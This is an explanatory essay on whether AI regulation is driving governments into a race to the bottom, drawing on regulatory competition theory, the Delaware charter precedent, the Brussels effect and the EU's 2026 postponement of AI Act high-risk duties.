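# The regulatory race to the bottom in AI governance

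## The argument for a race to the bottom and the conditions it needs

In a regulatory race to the bottom, governments loosen protective rules, or decline to write them, because other governments do. This leaves people less protected than they would be if those governments had chosen their rules together. The race is one form of regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract firms, capital or people from other jurisdictions. Such competition can also lead governments to rules that protect people while keeping the benefits of a technology, which lawyers and economists call a race to the top.

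For AI, the worry is about rules on matters such as safety testing, transparency, personal data and discrimination. Compliance costs companies money, large AI companies work in many countries, and most governments want the industry. A government with stricter rules than its neighbours may therefore fear that the next laboratory or data centre will go elsewhere. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, examined whether such competition was possible for AI, whether it was happening and whether it was desirable. She defines the bottom as a situation in which governments, keen on AI adoption and innovation, leave citizens and organisations unprotected from AI's risks. She adds that top and bottom are rarely objective, because a country's constitution and legal culture shape what it counts as adequate protection.

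### What the term leaves out

Regulatory arbitrage occurs when a firm places an activity where the rules suit it best, and it doesn't require any government to change its rules. The United Nations University, a UN research body, warns that the many layers of AI governance encourage arbitrage when developers find one jurisdiction's safety audits too burdensome. The academic law blog Völkerrechtsblog describes a variant in which companies operate from permissive jurisdictions and still reach restrictive ones through intermediaries. Arbitrage becomes part of a race to the bottom only when governments loosen their rules because it is happening or because they fear it will.

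A second confusion is between a regulatory race and the race to build stronger AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition may lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, because testing takes time and the first company to market may gain a lasting advantage. Each company might prefer that all of them took more care, yet none wants to slow down alone. The logic resembles that of a regulatory race, but the competitors are companies, and regulation is one of the usual remedies. States such as the United States and China also race to build AI, but they can do so without weakening any protection, through subsidies, tax rebates and faster visas for engineers. National ambition may give a government a motive to cut rules, but it is not itself a regulatory race.

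Governments also change rules because the rules work badly. A legislature may delete a duty that duplicates another, or postpone one that firms cannot yet meet because the technical standards are missing. Smuha separates de-regulation, which undoes a law, from re-regulation, which revises it, but neither term identifies a government's reason for acting. Cases are difficult when officials give both reasons, saying that the rule was clumsy and that it was driving business away.

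### From towns to company charters

The theory of regulatory competition began with a more optimistic idea. Economists had shown that ordinary markets do not reveal how much of a public good, such as defence, people want, because each person does best by understating their demand to avoid the tax. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that the problem is smaller for local services because people can move. A family that cares about schools can choose a town that spends more on them, while someone else can choose a town with a municipal golf course. Their moves show what they are willing to pay for.

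The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that residents can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place. It also assumes that each town has a best size and tries to reach it, and that no town's services help or harm its neighbours. Tiebout knew that the last assumption often fails. For example, a town benefits if the next one sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers if the next one polices badly. He wrote that some merging of governments may be justified where such effects are large.

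In the strict version of his model, each town keeps its taxes and services fixed, and residents choose among the towns. A race to the bottom instead requires governments to change their rules to attract those who might move.

The classic dispute about governments of that kind comes from American company law. A company in the United States may incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its shareholders and managers. Loewenstein (2000), in *Delaware as Demon*, recounts how William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, attacked this arrangement in 1974. Of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in January 1973, 606 had incorporated in Delaware, and the incorporation business brought in roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. Cary argued that because managers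 choose where to incorporate, Delaware wrote law that pleased them at the expense of shareholders, and that it would match any state that tried to offer managers better terms. He wanted federal minimum standards to stop the race.

Ralph Winter, then also a law professor, answered in 1977 that the same competition would improve the law. In his account, investors who distrust a state's law pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Those companies then face a higher cost of capital, fall behind their competitors and see their share price drop, until someone buys them cheaply and reincorporates them in a state with better law. Managers who foresee this choose a state whose law investors like. Loewenstein doubted both men's premise that states compete for charters. He found little sign that any state other than Delaware did. Hardly any had built a specialised business court to rival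 Delaware's, though that court was one of its main attractions. He also found that Delaware's law had not moved steadily against shareholders in the twenty-five years after Cary wrote.

Events since 2024 fit the premise better. After a Delaware judge cancelled a $56 billion pay award to Tesla's chief executive, Tesla reincorporated in Texas. In 2025, Texas and Nevada passed laws that give directors and officers more protection from lawsuits. *Is “DExit” real?* (Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Delaware, which draws about 30% of its operating budget from the franchise tax on companies, narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records that same year and made conflict-of-interest transactions easier to defend. Yet few companies have left. Anderson (2026), in *The race for corporate America*, counted 29 announced moves to Texas and Nevada by the middle of 2026, compared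 with 36 in all of 2025, and the lawyers he interviewed saw no mass exodus. Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal (2026), in *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three*, expect the states to settle into niches, with widely held companies in Delaware and companies under a controlling shareholder in Nevada or Texas. That would be closer to Tiebout's sorting than to Cary's race.

Two points carry over to AI. First, a charter is about the easiest thing for a company to move, since its staff and offices stay where they are. Few companies have left Delaware even so, but the threat of departures helped change its law. Second, Winter's reply works only if the people the law should protect can see the danger and pay less because of it. Shareholders can do that, at least in principle. A job applicant wrongly rejected by recruitment software holds no shares in the company that made it and may not know that an employer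 used it. Askell and colleagues argue that even the buyers of AI systems usually know too little about a system's safety to pay less for a dangerous one.

### When loosening pays

Suppose two countries, A and B, have equally strict rules for AI and each gets a benefit of 5. If only one country loosens its rules, it draws business worth 3 from the other. The looser rules also cause harm of 2 in each country.

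If A loosens and B does not, A ends with 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 and B with 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. If both loosen, neither draws business from the other, and each bears the harm from its own loosening and from the other's, so each ends with 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. The table gives A's result first.

| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A loosens** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Loosening gives A 6 instead of 5 if B is strict, and 1 instead of 0 if B has loosened. A gains 1 either way, and so does B, so both loosen. They end up with 1 each, though they would have had 5 each if both had stayed strict. Neither government has misjudged its own interest, and neither can do better by acting alone, because a government that restores its strict rules while the other stays loose falls to 0.

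If loosening instead draws business worth only 1, a country that loosens alone gets 5 + 1 − 2 = 4, less than the 5 it gets if both stay strict. If the other country has already loosened, staying strict gives 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, more than the 1 it would get by loosening too. Each country does better by staying strict whatever the other does, so no race begins.

If loosening its rules brings a country business worth *b* and causes harm *h* at home and *e* abroad, the country's own result changes by *b* − *h*, whatever the other country does. The race therefore starts only when *b* exceeds *h*, and *e* has no effect on whether it starts. If *e* rises from 2 to 10 in the first example, each country still gains 1 by loosening, but the outcome when both loosen falls from 1 to −7. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people outside the jurisdiction that made the choice.

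The example also shows how a race to the bottom differs from the repair of a bad rule. Suppose the strict rule was so clumsy that dropping it would bring each country 5 in useful products, with no business moving between them. Each would gain 5, suffer harm of 4, including the share caused by its neighbour, and end at 6, better off than before. Either country would have had reason to drop the rule even without a rival.

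Real governments do not know these numbers. They must estimate how much business they will lose because of a rule, often with help from companies that want the rule removed. A government that estimates *b* at 3 when it is really 1 will loosen the rule and gain nothing.

### Is competition over AI rules possible?

Smuha takes from earlier writers five conditions under which competition between governments should produce the best rules, and she tests AI against each.

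1. *Governments must hold the power to decide separately.* For AI they did: when she wrote, no international body could bind states.
2. *Information about the different regimes must be free and clear.* In practice the rules are complex and several areas of law interact. Those who can pay a team of specialised lawyers have an advantage, and this applies to governments as well as to firms.
3. *Governments must be able to change course quickly.* States are slower than Tiebout's towns, and the European Union, where 27 member states have to cooperate, is slower still. Much depends on the instrument, since an executive or an agency can usually act faster than a legislature.
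4. *Moving must be cheap.* It seldom is. Makers of physical products with AI inside need factories, other AI companies need data centres and a great deal of energy, and immigration law restricts the movement of skilled staff.
5. *Local rules must have no large external effects.* Smuha expects a country that declines to protect people to feel much of the harm itself, which gives it a reason to regulate. But that reason disappears when a system is purely for export, as with tools for meddling in foreign elections or attacking foreign networks. It is also missing when a government does not regard the effect as harm, for instance because it places little value on individual privacy. And governments may simply overlook slow damage, such as damage to the environment.

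She concludes that it is doubtful these conditions hold, and notes that evidence on how easily firms can switch countries was lacking. They are conditions for a race to the top, so their absence does not by itself rule out a race to the bottom. If firms cannot move easily, *b* is small, which protects strict rules. But if a system harms only foreigners, *h* is zero, and any business gained is reason enough to loosen the rules.

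The fourth condition may also be less reassuring than it seems, because a company can reward a lenient government by building its next laboratory in that country, without moving an existing one. In an industry that is building quickly, the location of the next laboratory matters a good deal.

### Was it happening in 2021?

Smuha found that the feared race had not fully materialised. Microsoft and IBM had called for binding rules on some uses of AI, and governments in China as well as the West feared a public backlash if they did nothing. Governments had also come to see trust as a selling point. Smuha cites a study by the Capgemini Research Institute, part of a consulting company, in which consumers were more loyal to companies with ethical AI and more willing to spend money with them. This argument is close to Winter's, with customers in place of investors, and it has the same weakness,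 because it covers only people who buy the product and can judge it. Critics at the time doubted that buyers would pay for ethics at all.

She adds a reason why a government might want to regulate first. When country A adopts new requirements, its companies learn to meet them. Companies in country B that sell to A must meet them too, which adds a cost that competitors selling only within B avoid, so the exporters press B's government for similar rules. When B eventually adopts them, the rest of its companies have to catch up with rivals in A that have already absorbed the expense. This is one route to the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad. The argument holds only if A has a large, open market, as the EU does, and B's exporters ask for stricter rules at home instead of lobbying A for weaker ones.

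In 2021, the evidence suggested that governments were slowly converging. Japan, Canada, China, Singapore, Australia and Dubai, among others, had published final or draft ethics guidelines. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, agreed on common principles with six partner countries in May 2019. A month later, the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. China and the United States still competed within these efforts, each seeking to lead the international committee writing technical standards for AI.

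This is rather weak evidence against a race to the bottom. Nearly all the texts were voluntary, as Smuha herself stresses, and a voluntary principle places little burden on a company and gives its government little to concede. The pressure to loosen rules should appear when binding duties are close, and in 2021 the European Commission was only about to propose its AI law. Smuha was cautiously optimistic, and only about the immediate danger.

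### Would common rules be better?

Common rules might keep competition from ending at 1 each. Smuha writes that they would give people everywhere some basic safeguards and stop any one country from starting a race, but she raises two difficulties. The first is that countries with different values may be able to agree only on the safeguards that the least protective of them will accept. If the agreement also holds stricter countries to that level, overall protection falls, so she would let each country go further within its own borders. The second is that countries may break the agreement. In the two-country example, a country gains 1 by breaking it, so the agreement holds only if the penalty is greater than 1. Voluntary guidelines carry no such penalty, and states are least likely to accept penalties in areas where they guard their sovereignty most closely, such as military uses of AI.

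Even a protective and stable agreement would have drawbacks. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. If all countries adopt the same bad rule, the damage is worldwide, and no country is left to show that another rule works better. Countries' needs also differ. An economy that depends on easily automated jobs faces different problems from a rich one, and a common rule modelled on the rich country may suit it poorly.

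Smuha proposes "co-opetition", a term Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin had used for a mixture of cooperation and competition. Governments would agree on binding rules where harm crosses borders and let their approaches compete where harm is mostly domestic, perhaps above a common minimum standard. The example supports this division, since a government choosing alone leaves out the harm it causes abroad. But even with *e* at zero, two countries that both loosen their rules end at 3 each instead of 5, so competition over purely domestic harm can also leave both worse off if the business at stake is large enough.

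In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat companies as players with choices of their own. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or enforces harder, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, and companies may finally leave the market. The article identifies a trade-off that governments face when many play this game together. If they tolerate differences between their rules and some evasion, companies exploit the gaps, which is arbitrage. If each insists on its own rules and closes the gaps, companies must build separate products or abandon markets, which is fragmentation, and they lose the savings from making one product for the whole world.

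Harmonisation would ease both problems, but Lancieri and colleagues expect it mainly within clubs of countries with similar interests. They forecast "strategic fragmentation": governments keep their independence where they think it matters most, as with computing power and training data, and cooperate selectively elsewhere. They illustrate their stylised model with cases from competition, privacy and intellectual property law, but do not measure how often each outcome occurs. They do correct Smuha's account of convergence, which she welcomes if the common level is high enough. They think the greatest risk is a convergence that companies bring about themselves, by persuading governments everywhere to leave them alone.

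They also stress regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they regulate. Capture can weaken a rule even without foreign competition. Companies that want less regulation and the officials they have captured both have strong reason to say that other countries are more lenient, so outsiders may find it hard to tell capture from a race to the bottom.

### Three questions for any government

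Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, environmental, corporate and financial regulation. They argue that a race needs firms that move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments that set their rules to influence those moves. They concluded that real races are rare because these two conditions seldom occur together. More often, domestic politics produced a patchwork of different rules, and where rules did converge, the usual cause was imitation or deliberate harmonisation. Their two conditions, together with the definition of a race to the bottom, give three questions to ask of any government that has eased its AI rules.

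Loosening protections, delaying them and declining to write them can all count as part of a race to the bottom. Smuha treats a decision not to legislate as a form of regulation because it leaves the matter to the market. A postponed duty, such as those the EU put off in its AI Act in 2026, protects nobody until it applies. But a shorter law is not always weaker, so the comparison has to be between the protections people could rely on before and after the change.

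It is hardest to establish whether rivals' rules, or fear of losing business, caused a regulatory change. Officials may cite competitiveness to justify a change they wanted anyway, or cite simplification when they are worried about investors. The order of events can help show the cause, as can any sign that the government would have acted without a rival.

**Did firms or investment respond?** A company's threat to leave is evidence of pressure on the government, but evidence of a response has to come from where the company later hires and builds, along with some reason to think that rules drove those choices rather than cheap power or a large market. If nothing moved, the government may have given up protection for business that was never at stake. Delaware's recent history suggests that the answer to the first question is yes, the answer to the second is probably yes, and the response asked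 about in the third has so far been modest.

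## The Brussels effect and how firms respond to strict rules

A company that faces a strict rule in one market can follow it everywhere, follow it only where the law requires, withhold the product from that market, or close its business there. Its choice depends first on whether the law applies where goods are made or where they are sold. A limit on factory emissions applies where the factory stands, so a company can escape it by building elsewhere. A safety standard for toys applies where shops sell them, so a toymaker that moves its headquarters abroad must still meet it.

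The AI Act works mostly like the toy standard. As *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes, it binds any provider that places an AI system on the EU market. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people use a system's output inside it. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an employer that uses one to screen applicants.) A company with European customers therefore can't avoid the Act by staying in California or moving there.

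In the two-country example, if A's rules apply to every product sold in A, wherever the company is based, B can offer companies little by being lenient, because they must still meet A's rules to sell there. This reduces *b*, the business B can attract, but not to zero. A young company that sells mainly in A bears the cost of complying on nearly all its sales, while a foreign rival bears it on only some. A founder may therefore prefer to start in B and enter A later.

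### The scope and duties of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk, which *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) lists as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans the unacceptable uses. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, meet standards for data, document the system, keep logs, inform users, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. The system must also pass a conformity assessment, which the provider often carries out itself. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these high-risk duties in July 2026. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

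The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are usually exempt from the documentation duty but not from the other two. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and secure their models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the provider can contest this.

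These duties have covered new models since 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2027 as the deadline for older ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict or recall them, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. A voluntary code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, offers a standard way to comply. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that a company that declines to sign must still comply with the Act and show this in another way.

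### Bradford's conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the term loosely, and distinguishes a law's own reach beyond the EU from its adoption by foreign companies and legislatures. An American company that follows the Act for its German customers is obeying the law. The de facto Brussels effect begins when the company gives the same protection to customers in Brazil, whom the Act does not cover.

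Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict standards, targets that cannot easily move away, and non-divisibility, meaning that separate versions of a product are expensive. The standard precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. Many websites worldwide began showing its consent requests to all visitors, and many countries passed similar laws.

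The EU is a large market, with some 450 million consumers. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) note in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that multinational companies serve much of it. This matters because only companies that also have customers elsewhere can extend EU rules to other markets.

The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain than it looked in 2022, when it was rated high. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) relays a warning that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises models, has too few resources for its mandate. It also notes that Europe has no harmonised technical standard for general-purpose models yet. The AI Act is stricter on model developers than almost any other law, but while a high-risk duty is postponed, companies have no practices for complying with it that they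 could extend abroad.

The fourth condition fits AI well. The Act targets sales to people in Europe, who will not emigrate to buy software. Siegmann and Anderljung add that if compliance makes a product more expensive or worse and European customers stop buying it, the market shrinks and a company loses less by leaving.

The remaining condition is divisibility, and most of the argument about AI depends on it. Suppose a company would earn 10 in the EU before compliance, and adapting its product for the EU costs 4. Selling the adapted product in the rest of the world costs another 3, in paperwork and lost customers. Keeping a second version to sell there instead costs 5. One version leaves the company with 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 and two versions leave it with 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, so it follows the EU rule everywhere.

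If the second version costs only 1, selling two versions leaves the company 5, and the protection applies only within the EU. If a second version and worldwide compliance each cost 7, the company would lose 1 either way, so it does better to withhold the product from the EU, even though complying there costs less than half of what it would earn there. Indivisibility can therefore spread a rule abroad or keep a product out of the EU.

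### What forecasters expected in 2022

When the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast that companies would follow parts of it outside the EU (a de facto effect) and that foreign legislatures would adopt parts of it. They cited an estimate that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. For some of these systems, a developer would have to change a basic feature early on and then maintain two sets of technology, which they call "early forking". They thought a de facto effect particularly likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

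Foreign legislatures might copy the Act because they thought it was good law, because the EU promoted it in international bodies, or because the EU tied it to trade. Copying it would also cost less if companies already complied. China was expected to borrow more from the Act than the United States would, since it had often borrowed from EU law before.

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler forecast a more limited effect that same year. He expected AI in physical products to follow EU rules widely because a second production line is expensive, but he thought foreign manufacturers and governments would help write the technical standards. For software, he distinguished platforms from local systems. LinkedIn would struggle to run a separate European model because it recommends job candidates using data from a network that crosses borders. But a developer that builds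 a separate CV-ranking model for each employer can comply for its European clients and skip the expensive steps for the others. Engler expected chatbot notices to spread across websites because they cost almost nothing, but thought their spread would matter little for the same reason.

Engler's approach is more useful because it is based on how expensive each kind of software is to split into separate versions for different markets. But neither forecast has really been tested, because both rest largely on the high-risk duties, which do not yet apply, and both predate the final rules for general-purpose models.

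### Can a company sell one model under two sets of rules?

The current dispute concerns those newer rules. According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argued in April 2026 that the GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process data, after which they had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. AI is different in this argument because the expensive part, the trained model, can be identical everywhere, and only the documentation around it differs. A provider can give European customers a full set of risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum, at little extra cost.

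Christoph allows an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where the law may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even for these models, he expects EU rules to shape practice only if the EU spells them out early enough. Iradukunda had gone further in October 2025, arguing that all the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself. She argued that customising a model for each market costs so much that the code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

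The two agree more than the dispute suggests, since both see the best chance of influence at the frontier. They disagree about how much of the code changes the model, and "throughout" seems too strong. Some of the measures the code suggests do change the model, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. Others leave the model itself unchanged, such as screening what users type and what the model answers, or limiting who gets access, and a company can apply these only in Europe.

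Testing falls in between. Once a company has tested a model for the AI Office, it knows the results wherever it sells the model, but EU law does not require it to share them with other governments. Several large developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before the code existed, so their use of the same tests worldwide would not by itself prove a Brussels effect.

### What companies have written into their policies

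*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan et al., 2025) looked for traces of regulation in 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents, collected up to August 2025 from 11 providers in five countries. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly cited the AI Act, and it did so in a supplementary document.

The GDPR had a much greater influence. Five providers, including DeepSeek in China, named a "data controller", a term from that law, and several had replaced "personal information" with the GDPR's "personal data". But some of the protection remained regional. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and xAI moved the rights it grants under European law into a European addendum in February 2025. Companies found it easy to divide the paperwork by region, much as Christoph would expect.

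The study is weak evidence against the AI Act's influence. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in the month data collection ended, and much of what they require belongs in technical files and training-data summaries rather than privacy policies. Repeating the study on those documents would be more informative.

### Which governments have followed

Schwab and colleagues tested whether rules spread through legislatures. Between June and July 2026, they searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

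Sixteen of the twenty had something in at least three areas, but only 85 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU held 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions held none. Evaluation shows the gap most clearly. The researchers found 136 provisions on it, of which six were binding and only two reached the company that built the model. One is in the AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. (Their abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which does not fit their own count.)

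The EU fits the researchers' categories best, but that is to be expected because they based the categories partly on the AI Act. They did not study how each law came about, and similar rules may have different origins. A rule's legal form also does not always show how companies respond to it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read a ministry's guidance as an order. The sample also omits the United States, where California has its own law on frontier models, SB 53.

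The countries that commentators most often describe as followers have taken different paths. *Burying the Brussels Effect AI Act Inspires Few Copycats*, from the Washington research centre CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and singled out two Peruvian laws that echo the EU's. The countries' positions at the end of July 2026 were as follows.

- **South Korea** has a general AI law in force, with a decree from January 2026. Its computing threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two further tests. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk and outside the Korean class.
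- **Brazil** has had a general bill before its Congress since 2023 and has not enacted it. Its binding provisions come from narrower instruments, including rules for AI in the courts and for synthetic material in election campaigns.
- **Canada** let its proposed AI law lapse when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A Canadian expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed did not expect a general law, because the government gives priority to commercial use of AI.
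- **Peru** has binding criminal law on some uses of general-purpose AI, but nothing on evaluating models, assessing systemic risk or reporting incidents.

One expert described the Chilean government's bill as closely modelled on the AI Act. Companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would also impose binding duties on providers if they passed.

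Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, nonetheless see European AI rules influencing poorer countries in a similar way to the GDPR. They also report critics' doubts that these rules suit countries with different social norms and less capacity for enforcement. The mapping supports a modest version of their view. Governments have adopted the topics the EU's rules cover, and its category of high-risk systems, far more readily than its binding duties on model developers. So far, the Brussels effect gives a government that fears losing business little assurance that its rivals will soon impose the same costs.

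### Threats, delays and departures

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in several EU countries, and in 2025 it signed the code of practice.

Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 for alleged breaches of the GDPR, and OpenAI changed its product to get back into the market. A month later, as Tao and colleagues record, the company had added an explanation of its legal grounds for using personal data and notices about model training and children. It later published a separate document on opting out of training.

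Companies have withheld AI products from the EU more often than they have left, and in the best-known cases they launched late. Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023, about two months after opening it to 180 other countries and territories. Apple withheld Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones in 2024 and released them in spring 2025. Meta's assistant arrived at about the same time. Google's and Meta's disputes concerned the GDPR, while Apple's concerned the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. The AI Act's duties for models did not yet apply. No laboratory moved because of these delays.

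Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture deals for technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. European companies afterwards closed fewer deals than American ones and raised less money in each. This is some of the better evidence that a strict European rule can lose Europe business even when the rule applies based on where customers are, not where the company is based. But the study covers only the short run. If investors moved money from European companies to American ones, the comparison also counts that money twice, once as Europe's loss and once as America's gain. Nor does a drop in fundraising show that European companies relocated.

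The usual evidence for AI itself is a count of models. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that in 2024 American companies produced 40 large models, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three, and argues that the Act will widen the gap. The EU AI Act Newsletter replies that the Act can hardly explain Europe's lag, since many of its provisions had not taken effect. The timing supports the newsletter's view of the existing gap, though investors may react to a law before it applies. Neither argument separates the effect of AI rules from the effects of capital, energy or skilled staff. To do that, a study would have to compare similar companies that the Act burdens to different degrees, before and after its duties begin. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun.

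## Whether the European Union and the United Kingdom loosened their rules to compete

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in the EU on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. The United Kingdom had no such duties to postpone because its governments had chosen not to create any. Politicians in both places spoke of competitiveness, but the EU also had a practical problem to solve.

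### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk duties to start when technical standards or other guidance were ready, and set latest start dates in case of delay. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, preferred fixed dates and adopted the Commission's latest start dates. Their negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the Council approved it on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July. The law firm Cooley compares the old dates with the new.

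| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for systems built into products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
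| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |

Part of this postponement may be permanent. The Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 can therefore stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

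The Omnibus also weakened some duties. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's learning, which is an easier requirement to meet. Medium-sized companies get relief that the Act had reserved for small ones. Machinery containing AI moves from the Act's direct requirements to machinery law, although the Commission must add matching safety requirements under that law by August 2028.

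Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's proposals. A provider may decide that its system does too narrow a task to count as high-risk, even if employers or schools use it. The Commission proposed letting providers do this without registering the system in an EU database. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement but simplified it. They also allowed the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias only when strictly necessary.

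They also added the ban on intimate images. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led Parliament's work, explained at a press conference that "we all know what Grok and X did a few months ago" (Eunews, 2026). Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had made sexualised images of real people. The ban covers tools built to make such images and general systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards.

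Protection therefore fell for some people but not for others. The Commission maintained that its proposal would not lower protection, and it skipped a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The consumer organisation BEUC and several human rights groups disagreed, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament. The critics have the stronger case when it comes to job applicants and borrowers. Data protection and discrimination law still cover these people, but they must wait 16 months longer for the Act's own safeguards, which some systems may never have to meet.

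### The unfinished standards

The official reason for the delay is that companies lacked the means to comply. Recital 40 of the Omnibus cites late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, and says that keeping the old date would have raised costs significantly. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty, such as managing risk, into specific technical steps, and the law presumes that a company following those steps complies.

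The length of the delay fits well with the explanation that the technical standards were late. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the European standards bodies expected to finish several of the standards only by April 2027. Under the Commission's original formula, stand-alone systems would have had six months to comply after it confirmed that the standards were ready. If it had confirmed this in April 2027, the duties would have started in October 2027, two months before the date the legislators chose.

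Governments had also complained about the standards before the Commission acted. In mid-2025, according to CEPA, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said the rules were "confusing" without common standards and became the first EU leader to ask for a pause. Spain's digital minister wanted to align the timelines without pausing them. At the time, the head of the EU's AI Office still insisted that the August 2025 deadline for general-purpose models would hold, and it did.

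But missing standards explain only the delay. Companies could train their staff and enter a system in a database without a technical standard, and a late standard was no reason to give medium-sized companies lighter paperwork. Niestadt gives the Commission's estimate that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would have come from removing the duty to train staff, which didn't depend on standards. The new timetable would have saved €68 million to €204 million.

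### Draghi's case for a pause

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, supplied much of the argument for cutting these costs. In a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, he argued that heavy regulation could hold EU companies back compared with those in other blocs, because it adds to their costs and makes it harder for new companies to enter a market. The Commission built its economic programme on this report. Its *High-level conference on competitiveness* states that Draghi directly inspired 90% of the programme's flagship initiatives.

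A year later Draghi criticised the AI Act itself, calling it "a source of uncertainty" at a conference in Brussels on 16 September (Kroet and Genovese 2025). He accepted the bans already in force but wanted the EU to suspend the high-risk phase until it better understood the drawbacks. The blog Silicon Continent gives an example of what supporters of a pause had in mind. An American entrepreneur whose software adapts lessons to each pupil said he would not enter the European market because such a product would soon be illegal there. According to the blog, the Act treats the software as high-risk, which subjects it to strict duties but does not ban it, and forbids one feature, inferring pupils' emotions. The Omnibus leaves that prohibition in place.

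Under the rule the entrepreneur complains about, he would lose European customers, and European pupils would lose a product that might or might not be good for them. This isn't a case of a company moving to a country with looser rules. Europe could have reason to fix such a rule even if no other government existed.

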